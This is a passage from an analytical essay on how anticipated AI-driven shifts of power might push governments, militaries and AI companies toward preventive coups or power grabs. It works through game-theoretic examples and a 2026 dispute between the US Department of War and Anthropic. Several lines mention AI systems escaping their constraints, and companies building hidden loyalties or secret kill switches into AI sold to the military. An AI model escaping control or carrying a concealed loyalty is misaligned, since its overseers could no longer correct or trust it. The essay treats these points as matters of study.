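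The law deters plotters less when they already hold office. A president who postpones an election under emergency powers may lose only some reputation if the courts stop him, while generals who fail in a coup may lose their lives. Plotters who succeed no longer need to fear the law, because they then control the prosecutors. The law therefore mainly deters factions with a fair but uncertain chance of success, since those that expect to fail have the least reason to act anyway.

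### Catching up, and waiting for the next election

A state that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If a rival can steal the leader's research, the lead disappears. If security is good enough to prevent theft, the rival may turn to force. Very tight security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy in one attack.

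Steady progress also favors waiting, because rivals can build similar systems before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. But if rivals could not match the leader's progress, everyone could see early who would win the race, and the losing side would have plenty of time to attack.

In a democracy, a faction that is losing power has a less destructive way to recover it, because a party that wins an election gains lawful authority over the ministries that buy, inspect and regulate AI. The value of waiting for an election depends on whether it comes before a decisive system is ready. Suppose again that whoever holds office at that point will rule for good. An opposition party has a 45 percent chance of winning the next election. A coup would have a 20 percent chance of success and would destroy a tenth of the prize, so its expected value is 18 percent of the prize. If the election is sure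 to come before the system is ready, waiting is worth 45 percent of the prize. Waiting remains better as long as the party thinks the chance of a fair election in time is above 40 percent.

That figure has to account for the risk that the government cancels or rigs the vote and the risk that AI arrives too soon. Early, credible elections therefore matter more for stability than the party's exact strength in the polls. An army command or a company has no election to wait for, but it can hope that a friendlier government will take office.

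### Leaders who do not believe it

Leaders who think superintelligence is fantasy won't start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues expect this complacency to reduce the risk of preventive war, but also to make leaders underrate the danger of uncontrolled AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seems to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The paper also predicts that China will follow American progress closely, so this doubt might not last.

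Some leaders already talk as if the stakes in AI were total, but their slogans are poor evidence of what they would risk. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his government has allowed Nvidia to ship some advanced chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

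Actors who are unsure whether they will lose power, but don't dismiss the possibility, may be pushed either to act or to wait. A RAND summary circulated in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty about artificial general intelligence could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

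Domestic factions probably differ more in what they know than the United States and China do. The heads of AI companies see new systems first, while most party leaders and generals learn of them from the news or from advisers. The people with the most to lose may therefore be the last to foresee the shift in power, which would keep them passive but may also lead them to change their minds all at once.

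### Dealing with a rival at home

Domestic factions have many ways to make a rival's power harmless without fighting, while states have few. A government can regulate a company, tax it, buy a stake in it or take it over. A company can fund parties and hire former officials. A general who expects to lose can change sides. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes prevent competitors from cutting corners on safety, but that this is difficult beyond a sovereign state's borders.

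These options reduce the need for a coup or a revolt because they let a weaker faction share in the stronger one's gains. A party that owns part of an AI company profits from its success, much as the army in the oil example would have profited from a secure part of the oil revenue. But that stake is safe only while the people in power obey the courts, and someone who joins the winning side has no better guarantee.

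The same tools can also start a conflict. When Kabila dismissed his army's chief of staff, he used a power that any president has, and the war began within weeks. Regulation that leaves a company in business is a less harmful substitute for conflict. But if the company's leaders expect it to lead to their arrest, they have reason to act while they still control their systems.

### Costly measures short of a fight

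A side can sometimes keep the peace by passing up a valuable opportunity. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model two states that share the gains from trade while one of them is rising. The rising state can permanently remove a trade barrier at any time, which would enlarge their shared market. In some cases it does better by leaving the barrier in place, because the declining state then has less to win from a trade war.

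Suppose the open market is worth 1 a year and the market with the barrier is worth 0.6, and both states value next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's. The declining state would win a trade war with probability 0.7 this year and 0.4 from next year. A war costs each side 1, paid once, and the winner takes the market forever. If the rising state opens the market now, war is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the declining state. The best peace it can believe in gives it all of this year's market and, from next year, what it could then get by fighting, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 10 − 1) = 3.7. The declining state therefore attacks.

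If war comes while the barrier is in place, the market stays at 0.6 forever, because in the model a war prevents the rising state from ever opening it. War is then worth only 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2 to the declining state, while peace can give it up to 3.3, so it accepts peace. The rising state removes the barrier the next year, when the declining state is too weak to profit from a war.

| | Declining state | Rising state | Both together |
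|---|---|---|---|
| Market opened now, followed by war | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Barrier kept for a year, no war | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |

The barrier prevents a war, but the two sides lose 0.4 for one year. It does not compensate the declining state, which ends up with about half of what it would have got from a war over the open market.

Liu and Wen give three conditions for such a peace. The shift in power must be large enough to provoke a war. The barrier must do enough damage, which in this example means cutting the market by at least 38 percent. And the rising state must prefer a smaller market in peace to a war over the full one. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a war would freeze the barrier. If the winner could remove it a year later, war would be worth about 5.7 to the declining state, and the barrier would not deter it. Liu and Wen say their conclusions hold as long as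 war makes open trade sufficiently unlikely.

They apply the model to the United States and China, arguing that barriers kept the peace until China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and that removing those barriers prepared the way for the trade war of 2018. American domestic politics changed a great deal in the more than sixteen years between the two events, so the history illustrates the model but does not test it.

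An AI company that feared a takeover could apply the same idea by leaving its most valuable system unfinished. This would discourage a government or plotters only if they could not finish the system themselves, for instance because the engineers would leave. Once AI can do most of the research, the new owners may not need the engineers, in which case an unfinished system would offer little protection.

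Liu and Wen cite Schram (2021), in which the declining side starts a low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise. Suppose an army's chance of beating a party is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3, a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, and both sides are very patient. A coup is worth 0.56 of the prize to the army, and the party can credibly promise it only 0.44. Now suppose the army can hold the party's chance at 0.5 by constant interference that wastes 0.03 of the prize. The party can then claim 0.4 and credibly leave the army up to 0.57, which is more than a coup is worth, so the army doesn't need one.

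Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use this kind of interference against each other, in the form of sabotage. Within a state, it could take the form of investigations, budget cuts, lawsuits or blocked appointments. It is wasteful and unpleasant, and someone who saw only the quarrels might think a coup was coming when the quarrels were preventing one.

Liu and Wen also cite Krainin and colleagues (2022), who found that open capital markets can solve the commitment problem. This is probably because a rising side can borrow against its future income to pay its rival more at the start. In the oil example, a coup was worth 5.6 budgets to the army and the party's best offer was worth 4.24, so the party would have to borrow about 1.36 budgets and hand them over with this year's revenue. Lenders would have to trust the party to repay, and the army would need to keep the money where the party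 could not reach it later.

A threatened side can also spend on surviving the shift instead of stopping it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and build defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it. In Powell's terms, such spending raises what a side can secure later and so makes the shift smaller. A domestic faction could similarly protect its communications, funds and legal standing, provided its rivals didn't mistake this for preparation to strike.

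### Civil war and AI

Little of the research on AI and war covers civil wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) try to fill this gap in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which deals with all conflicts other than wars between great powers, including civil wars. They examine how such conflicts could make AI more dangerous but not whether AI makes civil wars more likely, so their work can't show whether factions will act early. It suggests, though, that a civil war in an age of advanced AI could do more harm than the factions expect.

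One danger is that outside powers join in. Kempkey and colleagues count six foreign states involved in Sudan's war, with Russian and American naval forces operating nearby. Another is that a government worn down by a long war gives AI systems the work of missing officials, including intelligence, coordination and even decisions, which would give a badly controlled system more power. They consider this second danger more speculative, and their ratings measure their confidence that a risk would rise, not the size of the increase. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the country, so it would do little to restrain a faction that considers only its own losses. Foreign intervention is a stronger deterrent, unless the faction expects the foreigners to take its side.

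A faction that expected to lose office would have less to fear from waiting if it also expected to remain able to hurt the ruler, and the ruler would have more reason to offer it a share. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, and reached 260 in the first half of 2023. These attacks reflect the spread of human skill with drones, not advanced AI. If capable AI systems spread in the same way, even a ruler with automated forces might still face rebels who could hurt him.

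## How mutual suspicion and public warnings could start a scramble for power

A faction acts on the shift in power it expects, and its expectation may be wrong. The army command that struck before a president could acquire automated forces would still have struck if he had secretly canceled the order, because it would not have known. Rivals can fight even when neither expects to grow weaker, if each thinks the other is about to strike.

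### How a precaution turns into a threat

Imagine a president who worries that the leaders of an AI company have built a hidden loyalty into the systems they sell to the army. He has no evidence, so he places a few trusted officials inside the company to watch. The company's leaders know they have hidden nothing, and they see the president placing his people close to the most powerful AI in the country. They limit what the officials can look at and build a secret switch that would disable the army's systems if he ever used them against his opponents. When the officials find the switch, the president has the evidence he lacked, and he sends the police to take over the company before its leaders can use it.

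Nobody in this story wanted to rule alone, and the switch is plausible. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that a well-meaning company might build a secret loyalty into its AI systems so it could stop a government from misusing them to seize power.

The political scientist John Herz named this pattern the security dilemma in 1950. The steps one side takes to feel safe make the other less safe, the other responds in kind, and both may end up less safe than before. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the danger is greatest when attack is easier than defense and when preparations for the two look alike. A secret switch in an army's AI looks the same whether its builders mean to prevent a coup or to stage one. An order that military AI must obey the president directly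 is just as ambiguous, since he may be planning to seize power or may be afraid of disloyal generals.

Barry Posen's *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993) applied the idea to countries where the central government is collapsing and ethnic groups suddenly have to protect themselves. In Croatia in 1990, a new nationalist government cut the number of Serbs in the police. Local Serbs, who remembered how Croatian fascists had massacred Serbs in the Second World War, armed themselves and blocked roads, and many Croats took this as the start of a secession. But it is hard to tell whether violence grew out of mutual fear or was planned. The political scientist V. P. Gagnon argues that leaders in Belgrade deliberately provoked much of it to hold off challengers at home. If he is right, reassurance from the Croatian government would have achieved little.

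### The fear of a surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He asked whether a temptation to strike first that was too small to prompt an attack by itself could grow through such guesses until both sides attacked.

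Suppose two factions share a prize of 1 equally. A fight would destroy 0.3 of it. Each would win with probability 0.5 if both attacked at once, or 0.65 if it struck while the other was waiting. Faction A can then expect:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| A strikes | 0.455 | 0.35 |

A does best when both wait, but if it thinks B is more than 30 percent likely to strike, striking is the better choice. Suspicion is dangerous here only when combined with a first-strike advantage. Without one, waiting would never be worse than striking, however much A feared an attack.

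Suppose neither faction knows what kind of leaders the other has, but both know how common each kind is. One leader in ten wants sole power and will strike regardless. Another quarter think moving first adds 0.2 to their chance of winning, and they strike if they see more than a 7 percent risk that the other side will attack. The rest think it adds 0.15 and strike only if the risk is above 30 percent. The first group creates a 10 percent risk, which is enough to make the second group strike. That raises the risk to 35 percent, so the rest strike too. Both sides attack, although in 81 of every 100 such pairs neither wanted sole power. If only 15 percent of leaders were in the second group, the risk would stop at 25 percent and the rest would wait.

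*Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, proves a more general result. Even when almost every possible rival prefers mutual restraint, a small chance of facing one who does not can make an arms race certain. If that chance is small enough, exchanging non-binding messages can remove nearly all of the danger.

### What better information can end

Talks can work in Schelling's situation because a faction that expects its rival to wait also wants to wait. Waiting brings it 0.5 and striking only 0.455, so both factions will keep a promise of peace as long as each believes the other will. But talks would change nothing in the oil example, because the army would strike even if it were sure that the party's leaders were sincere.

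Inspection can therefore end the quarrel between the president and the AI company if inspectors can reliably show that the systems contain no hidden loyalty. It can also avert a preventive strike against an imaginary threat, such as a nonexistent arms program. But when a rival really is about to become much stronger, accurate information only confirms the reason to act.

A spiral of mutual suspicion can create a real shift in power, and with it a commitment problem. Suppose two evenly matched, very patient factions would destroy a tenth of the prize by fighting. To protect itself, A starts putting its own people into the police, which will raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. B can expect 0.45 of the prize from fighting now. Once A's people are in place, A can expect 0.585 from fighting and can demand at least that much, which leaves B at most 0.415. B therefore has reason to strike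 before then, even if it fully believes that A means no harm. Rivals have to clear up a misunderstanding before their precautions change the balance of power.

Reassurance is also risky if the suspicion is justified, because it gives an ambitious general time to prepare. But if the government treats a general as ambitious when he is only frightened, it may drive him to revolt.

### Warnings as a trigger

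Public warnings change what powerful people expect of one another. In the example above, a warning that raised the share of nervous leaders from 15 to 25 percent would make a fight certain where there had been a tense peace.

Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which counts the danger among the world's most pressing problems but advises most readers to bear it in mind instead of working on it directly. One of her reasons is that such work could "trigger a scramble for power", because people who think everyone else is trying to consolidate power may try to seize it first. She also warns that publicity could give ambitious people ideas and provoke opposition from those who stand to gain.

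Some remedies only move the risk from one actor to another. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave the example of auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, which might stop a company from staging a coup but would also weaken companies as a check on the government. Government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback. Software that helps citizens coordinate would help plotters too. She compared designing remedies to framing the US Constitution, where every check needs another check until someone judges the whole to be balanced. Asked whether companies or governments deserve more trust, she said there was no robust answer. If most of the risk lies with heads of government, as the analysis by nonplus estimates, transferring power from companies to the government could raise the total risk.

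Readers of Forethought's coup report debated the same problem. One imagined, without endorsing the idea, that cynical leaders might respond to the warning by installing allies to supervise the AI companies, moving against people they disliked and speeding up the race with China, so that if anyone seized power it would be their own side. Another replied that everyone should cooperate to prevent a coup, because only one small group can win such a contest, the odds of belonging to it are tiny, and allies often turn on each other. The first reader agreed but doubted that leaders see it that way, noting that both superpowers supported dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

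Whether a leader joins a scramble for power depends partly on how likely he thinks he is to win. If ten contenders are equally strong, each holds 10% of the prize in peace and can expect only 7% from a winner-takes-all scramble that destroys 30% of it. But a contender who puts his own chance of winning above one in seven expects to gain from the scramble. The head of a government or a leading AI company could easily believe that, and several could believe it at once.

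### Warnings as a means of coordination

Stead and Hobbs want to make these risks more prominent, so that more researchers study them and decision-makers take them into account. The argument is that almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose if a few people took control. Hadshar thinks this should make a very broad coalition possible.

The officers and officials who would join such a coalition can change the odds of a coup. Moving first brings a large advantage if they wait to see who is winning, as they do in Naunihal Singh's account of coups. That advantage shrinks if they have heard the warnings and resist whoever moves first. If their resistance cuts the advantage by 0.1 in the example, calm leaders would strike only if they put the risk of an attack above 77 percent, and nervous ones only above 53 percent. The ambitious tenth would then no longer frighten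 anyone else into striking.

The effect of a warning thus depends on who takes it seriously. People who fear a scramble must assume that moving first is an advantage, and that the warning either gives capable people a new idea or convinces them that their rivals already have it. The second effect seems more worrying, because company leaders and heads of state probably understand their own opportunities already. People who favor warnings must assume that the likely losers can still withhold something, such as their votes, obedience or labor, that they can see one another respond, and that they will agree on a remedy that restrains every contender, not just the one they dislike.

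Hadshar doubts parts of this. She notes that elites remain divided over other AI dangers that would also hurt them. Wars and unemployment may distract people, and backroom deals may be hard to tell from ordinary corruption. Rich people who expect to become much richer may not object. She also fears that fiery writing would turn the subject into a left-wing or right-wing cause and split the coalition. She first drafted her profile under the heading of AI-enabled coups, and changed it partly to get a duller title that people were less likely to fight about.

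If a warning comes when one contender is already close to a decisive advantage, the others may conclude that they have to act at once.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The American government quarreled openly with Anthropic in 2026. If this was preventive action, we should find that someone expected a shift in power, could not trust a promise of restraint, and accepted a loss to act early.

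The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, had used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other companies, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology of the department's break with Anthropic from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused because it wanted to keep exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products,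 and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

Both sides gave reasons that have little to do with who governs the country. Anthropic said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in November that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department told the court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under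 FASCSA* (2026).

Power was expected to shift only in a weak sense. The more the military relied on Claude, the more influence Anthropic would have over how it fought. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected that a supplier should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". But neither Hegseth nor Michael is on record as saying that Anthropic might take control of the state, or that the department had to act before it became too weak. By May the department had also agreed to use models and services from eight other suppliers, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems.

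The problem of trust is easier to find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a company statement that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the two exceptions did not interfere with them. The federal appeals court in Washington did not find this assurance enough. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority still held that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. The law the court applied does not require hostile intent. This resembles Fearon's reasoning that a rival's future ability to do harm matters more than its present wishes. Anthropic would not rely on the department to avoid the two uses and wanted limits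 written into the contract.

Better information might not have resolved these doubts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. If nobody can establish how an AI system will behave in a crisis, inspecting it cannot do much to reassure its users.

Breaking with Anthropic had a downside for the government, which still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed and remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity. But the timing came from a deadline that Hegseth himself had set, not from a risk that the government would soon lose its chance to act. If he had hoped to stop the company's rise, he failed, since it listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

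Some of the government's measures went well beyond finding a dependable supplier. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had barred defense contractors from all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and called the record behind its actions "slim". She ruled in August that the designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. The appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one in September, finding that the department had reasonable grounds. In October, 17 former national security officials asked for a rehearing, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and justified it afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration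 opposed a rehearing, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one.

The judges thus disagree about the government's case, but the rival explanations are both ordinary. One is that a military customer wanted a supplier that would not refuse, and the other is that officials wanted to punish a critic. The quarrel resembles a security dilemma in that each side described its own step as protection and the other's as an abuse of power. But misunderstanding played only a small part, because each side knew what the other was asking for and they disagreed about who should set the limits.

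The case also includes one example of a warning being used against the company that gave it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world. A company that calls its technology dangerous gives the government an argument for controlling it. The think tank's argument can't have caused the original break, which came more than eight months earlier.

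### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, executives of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that before the accord, OpenAI systems had escaped their constraints, researchers had issued warnings, and voters had wanted Congress to slow AI down. Trump opposed tighter regulation because he thought a slowdown could help Chinese firms.

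The companies' promise is unenforceable, and it covers how they develop AI, not whether they or the president will respect each other's position. Signing it required little of them, and the only power shift Trump mentioned was toward China. The accord is therefore not evidence of preventive action at home. At most it suggests that public alarm can bring rival companies and a president together. Much of that alarm was about AI escaping human control, which endangers them all, and alarm about one of them seizing power might have divided them.

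Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on October 4 and presented it as a consequence of the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with others including Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The group's stated aims are to keep the United States ahead and to protect the interests of all Americans. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, and will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing authorities.

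Clayton sounded as if he expected a shift in power when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." But he named foreign adversaries as the danger, so his remark belongs with the theory of rival states.

A suspicious opponent could still see the Force as the start of a power grab. It brings together the heads of the intelligence community, a competition regulator and the civil service's personnel office, along with an official who is in open conflict with a leading AI company, all of whom answer to the president. On November 5 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate AI cases and serve as the department's main contact with the Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, before they seek charges in cases involving AI. That notice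 would be useful to a president who wanted to protect friendly companies or pursue hostile ones.

The Force's stated purposes are more ordinary. The department's memorandum mentions misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, and governments often create bodies to coordinate their agencies. The Force did no visible harm, since it was set up to study and recommend, not to take over anyone's systems. A spiral would also require a defensive response, such as a company hiding a model from the government, and no such response appears in news reports up to late November.

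Clayton's group should finish its report around the beginning of February 2027. If it recommended that the White House take control of the companies' strongest systems, company leaders and the opposition party would have reason to fear a domestic power shift and time to act before it happened.

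## What makes a promise of restraint believable

An army command that fears a president with automated forces can accept him if he will be unable to take much from it later, or would gain nothing by trying. Suppose the army's chance of winning a fight is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2, a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, and both sides are very patient. The army strikes, because its chance of winning will fall by 0.3 and, at that level of damage, it can tolerate a fall of only 0.25.

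Any one of three changes would prevent the fight. The president could accept a smaller force, so that the army's chance of winning fell no lower than 0.25. Fighting could become destructive enough to ruin at least 23 percent of the prize. Or the loser could be sure of keeping at least a twelfth of what was left, which would reduce what either side gains by winning.

Making a fight more destructive is a crude way to prevent it, because any fight that still happens will be worse. Slowing the shift in power gives the president more time to pay, but very patient factions care mostly about the shift's total size. Most proposals therefore try to shrink the shift or protect the loser.

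### Giving up some future power

The president would gain by limiting his own force. If the army strikes now, he can expect 0.4 of the prize. If he buys only enough machines to bring the army's chance of winning down to 0.3, he can credibly offer the army the 0.4 it could get by striking now and keep 0.6.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising sides don't give up some of their power whenever a rival fears them. In his model, two sides divide a territory in each of two periods, and bargaining in either period can fail and end in war. If they bargain only over territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war. When Chadefaux lets them also bargain over the resources, such as troops or ships, that determine who would win in the next period, war never happens, however large or rapid the expected shift. The rising side hands over part of its strength in the first period,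 so it doesn't have to promise restraint in the second.

States have bargained over the sources of power. After the First World War the United States was building a navy that would overtake Britain's, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and Germany, with four other countries, put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority that could monitor them and impose fines. The authority had no soldiers, but Chadefaux argues that monitoring would give early warning of rearmament. These cases show that states make such bargains, but they are weaker evidence that the bargains prevented wars, since the navy treaty also saved money and the coal and steel community also promoted trade.

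Chadefaux then looks for conditions under which war can occur again. Some kinds of power can't be divided or transferred. A country can't give up half of its first nuclear weapon, and soldiers who hand over their guns keep their training. The rising side may then have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it endangers itself.

Giving up power is also harder when it means giving up prosperity. Chadefaux suggests that China might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbors. Fearon's model of gradual concessions, in which small transfers of territory never lead to war, assumes that both sides value the future equally. Chadefaux drops that assumption and finds that war can occur when they don't. A declining side that cares about later years needs a large concession now to protect its future strength, but a rising side that cares mainly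 about the present won't grant it.

A third rival can have the same effect. In the example, the president gains 0.2 of the prize by limiting his forces. If he would lose more than that in his dealings with a foreign enemy by having a smaller force, he would rather risk the coup. Finally, a leader can lose support at home by making a concession, or a successor can cancel it. Many right-wing politicians and officers in Japan saw Prime Minister Hamaguchi's signature of a further naval treaty in 1930 as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year.

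Advanced AI seems likely to meet all of these conditions. Engineers who delete a model remember how they built it. The system that raises a government's tax revenue may also plan its military operations. A president who limits his AI to reassure the opposition has to consider what foreign governments are building. He may also have only a few years left in office, while the officers who fear him plan for decades.

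### Partners and outside guarantors

A ruler can keep his strength and still give his rivals a means of defending themselves. Roessler and Ohls found this in countries where each ethnic group could retake the capital. Where the state is stronger, a ruling party can help make the ruler's promise believable. *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* argues that a dictator who gives up sole control over appointments can credibly promise ambitious people a long-term share of power. The promise depends on the party actually controlling access to office and on its members expecting it to last. Members then have more to gain from loyalty than from conspiring against him.

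A party's control over appointments would give it little power if AI did the officials' work, just as automated forces could leave an ethnic group unable to retake the capital. A ruler can stop honoring either arrangement without formally abolishing it.

Outsiders can sometimes supply the force that a weaker partner lacks. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), found that 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. She argues that the gap exists because a settlement requires rebels to disarm. In *Committing to Peace* (2002) she argues that settlements are much more likely to hold if an outside power guarantees both sides' safety while they disarm and the agreement divides power between them. Chadefaux cites her work as evidence that sharing or dividing military power after a civil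 war improves the prospects for peace. However, outsiders choose where to intervene, so some of the settlements they guaranteed might have lasted anyway.

A guarantee is reliable only while the guarantor is willing to bear the burden of enforcing it. In Rwanda, the United Nations sent about 2,500 soldiers to support the peace agreement of 1993. After extremists killed ten Belgian peacekeepers in April 1994, the Security Council cut the force to 270 while the genocide was under way. In Zimbabwe, a mostly British force supervised the ceasefire that led to independence in 1980, then left. The settlement reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for the white minority, but protected them for only seven years, and parliament abolished them in 1987.

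A guarantor also has to be stronger than the side it restrains. No foreign power could restrain a ruler whose AI gave him a decisive advantage over other states. Foreign suppliers could still threaten to cut off a ruler whose country imports its chips and models, but this would mean lost sales and would give the suppliers a say in who governs.

### Elections that losers accept

Losers of an election may obey the result because they expect another turn. Adam Przeworski proposed this in 1991, and *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006, an early draft) turns it into a formula. Both parties prefer elections to a fight when a party's chance at the polls lies within the same bargaining range that Powell gives for states. If a party has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight that destroys 0.2 of the prize, its chance at the polls must be between 48 and 68 percent. Below 48 percent the party prefers to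 fight, and above 68 percent its rival does. A party with many soldiers and few voters therefore has no reason to accept elections unless a fight would destroy much of the prize.

The formula describes parties before the vote, but a party that has just lost has to wait before it can gain anything. Suppose there is a vote every year and the party values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit this year. If it has a 50 percent chance of winning each vote, waiting is worth 4.5 budgets to it and fighting is worth 4.8, so it fights. If its chance is 60 percent, waiting is worth 5.4 and it accepts defeat. But if it also thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that this was the last fair election, it fights.

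Fearon objects that Przeworski's argument doesn't explain why anyone would use elections. If elections exist to share out turns in office, a coin flip would work too, and one could weight the coin to match each side's military strength. In the model he offers instead, a ruler divides the state's resources each year, and citizens can remove him if enough of them protest at once. If each citizen sees only his own share and small protests go unnoticed, nobody knows whether others are ready to protest, and the ruler keeps everything.

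A fixed election date solves this problem. If the ruler cancels the vote or rigs it blatantly, everyone notices and knows when to protest. The result also shows how many people are dissatisfied. The ruler accepts defeat because staying would bring the protest that removes him. The published version, Fearon (2011), keeps this argument.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applies similar reasoning to constitutional rights, treating their defense as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, as Fearon describes it, two groups have to agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either. Because their positions differ, the groups find it hard to agree without a shared rule, such as a constitution, that marks the limit of what the ruler may do.

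*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which competing elites prefer elections to other ways of sharing power even without the threat of an uprising. In Fearon's model, elections are also harder to sustain when the ruling faction controls the army. The faction may prefer to fight because nobody can credibly promise to compensate it after it steps down. A party system in which it can return to office restores its reason to comply, though voters then have less control over each party. Subtle fraud is another weakness because citizens may not agree that anyone has broken the rules. An opposition party that can observe and announce the fraud may help.

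Constitutions can lower the stakes so that losing is easier to bear. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution must lower the stakes for both ordinary citizens and powerful elites, and must give citizens clear points around which to resist. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, where the stakes stayed high. Most countries do worse. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. At a steady rate, that is a 4 percent chance of failure each year.

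Rules that nobody can change reassure rivals most, but they can become harmful as circumstances change. *How to make democracy self-enforcing after civil war* calls this a design dilemma, in which negotiators who make a pact more credible make it less adaptable. A country that wrote strict rules for AI early would face the same dilemma, because the technology would probably change in ways the rules didn't anticipate.

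Elections restrain a winner because the loser can hope to return to office and the public can remove a ruler who cheats. If the winner gained a decisive advantage, neither would be true. In Fearon's model, such an advantage would raise the number of protesters needed to depose the ruler above the number of citizens. Elections can decide who controls advanced AI and on what terms, but only if voters and parties settle this while they can still remove a government.

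### What it costs to break a promise

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest (2026), examines how a state about to gain a decisive advantage could convince others that it won't use it to destroy their independence. They write about the United States and its foreign adversaries. Promises cost nothing to make, so they look for costs that would make one believable, and they distinguish four kinds by when the state pays and whether its later conduct matters:

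| Kind of cost | Example | When the rising side pays | Effect on a leader who wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Restrains him if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
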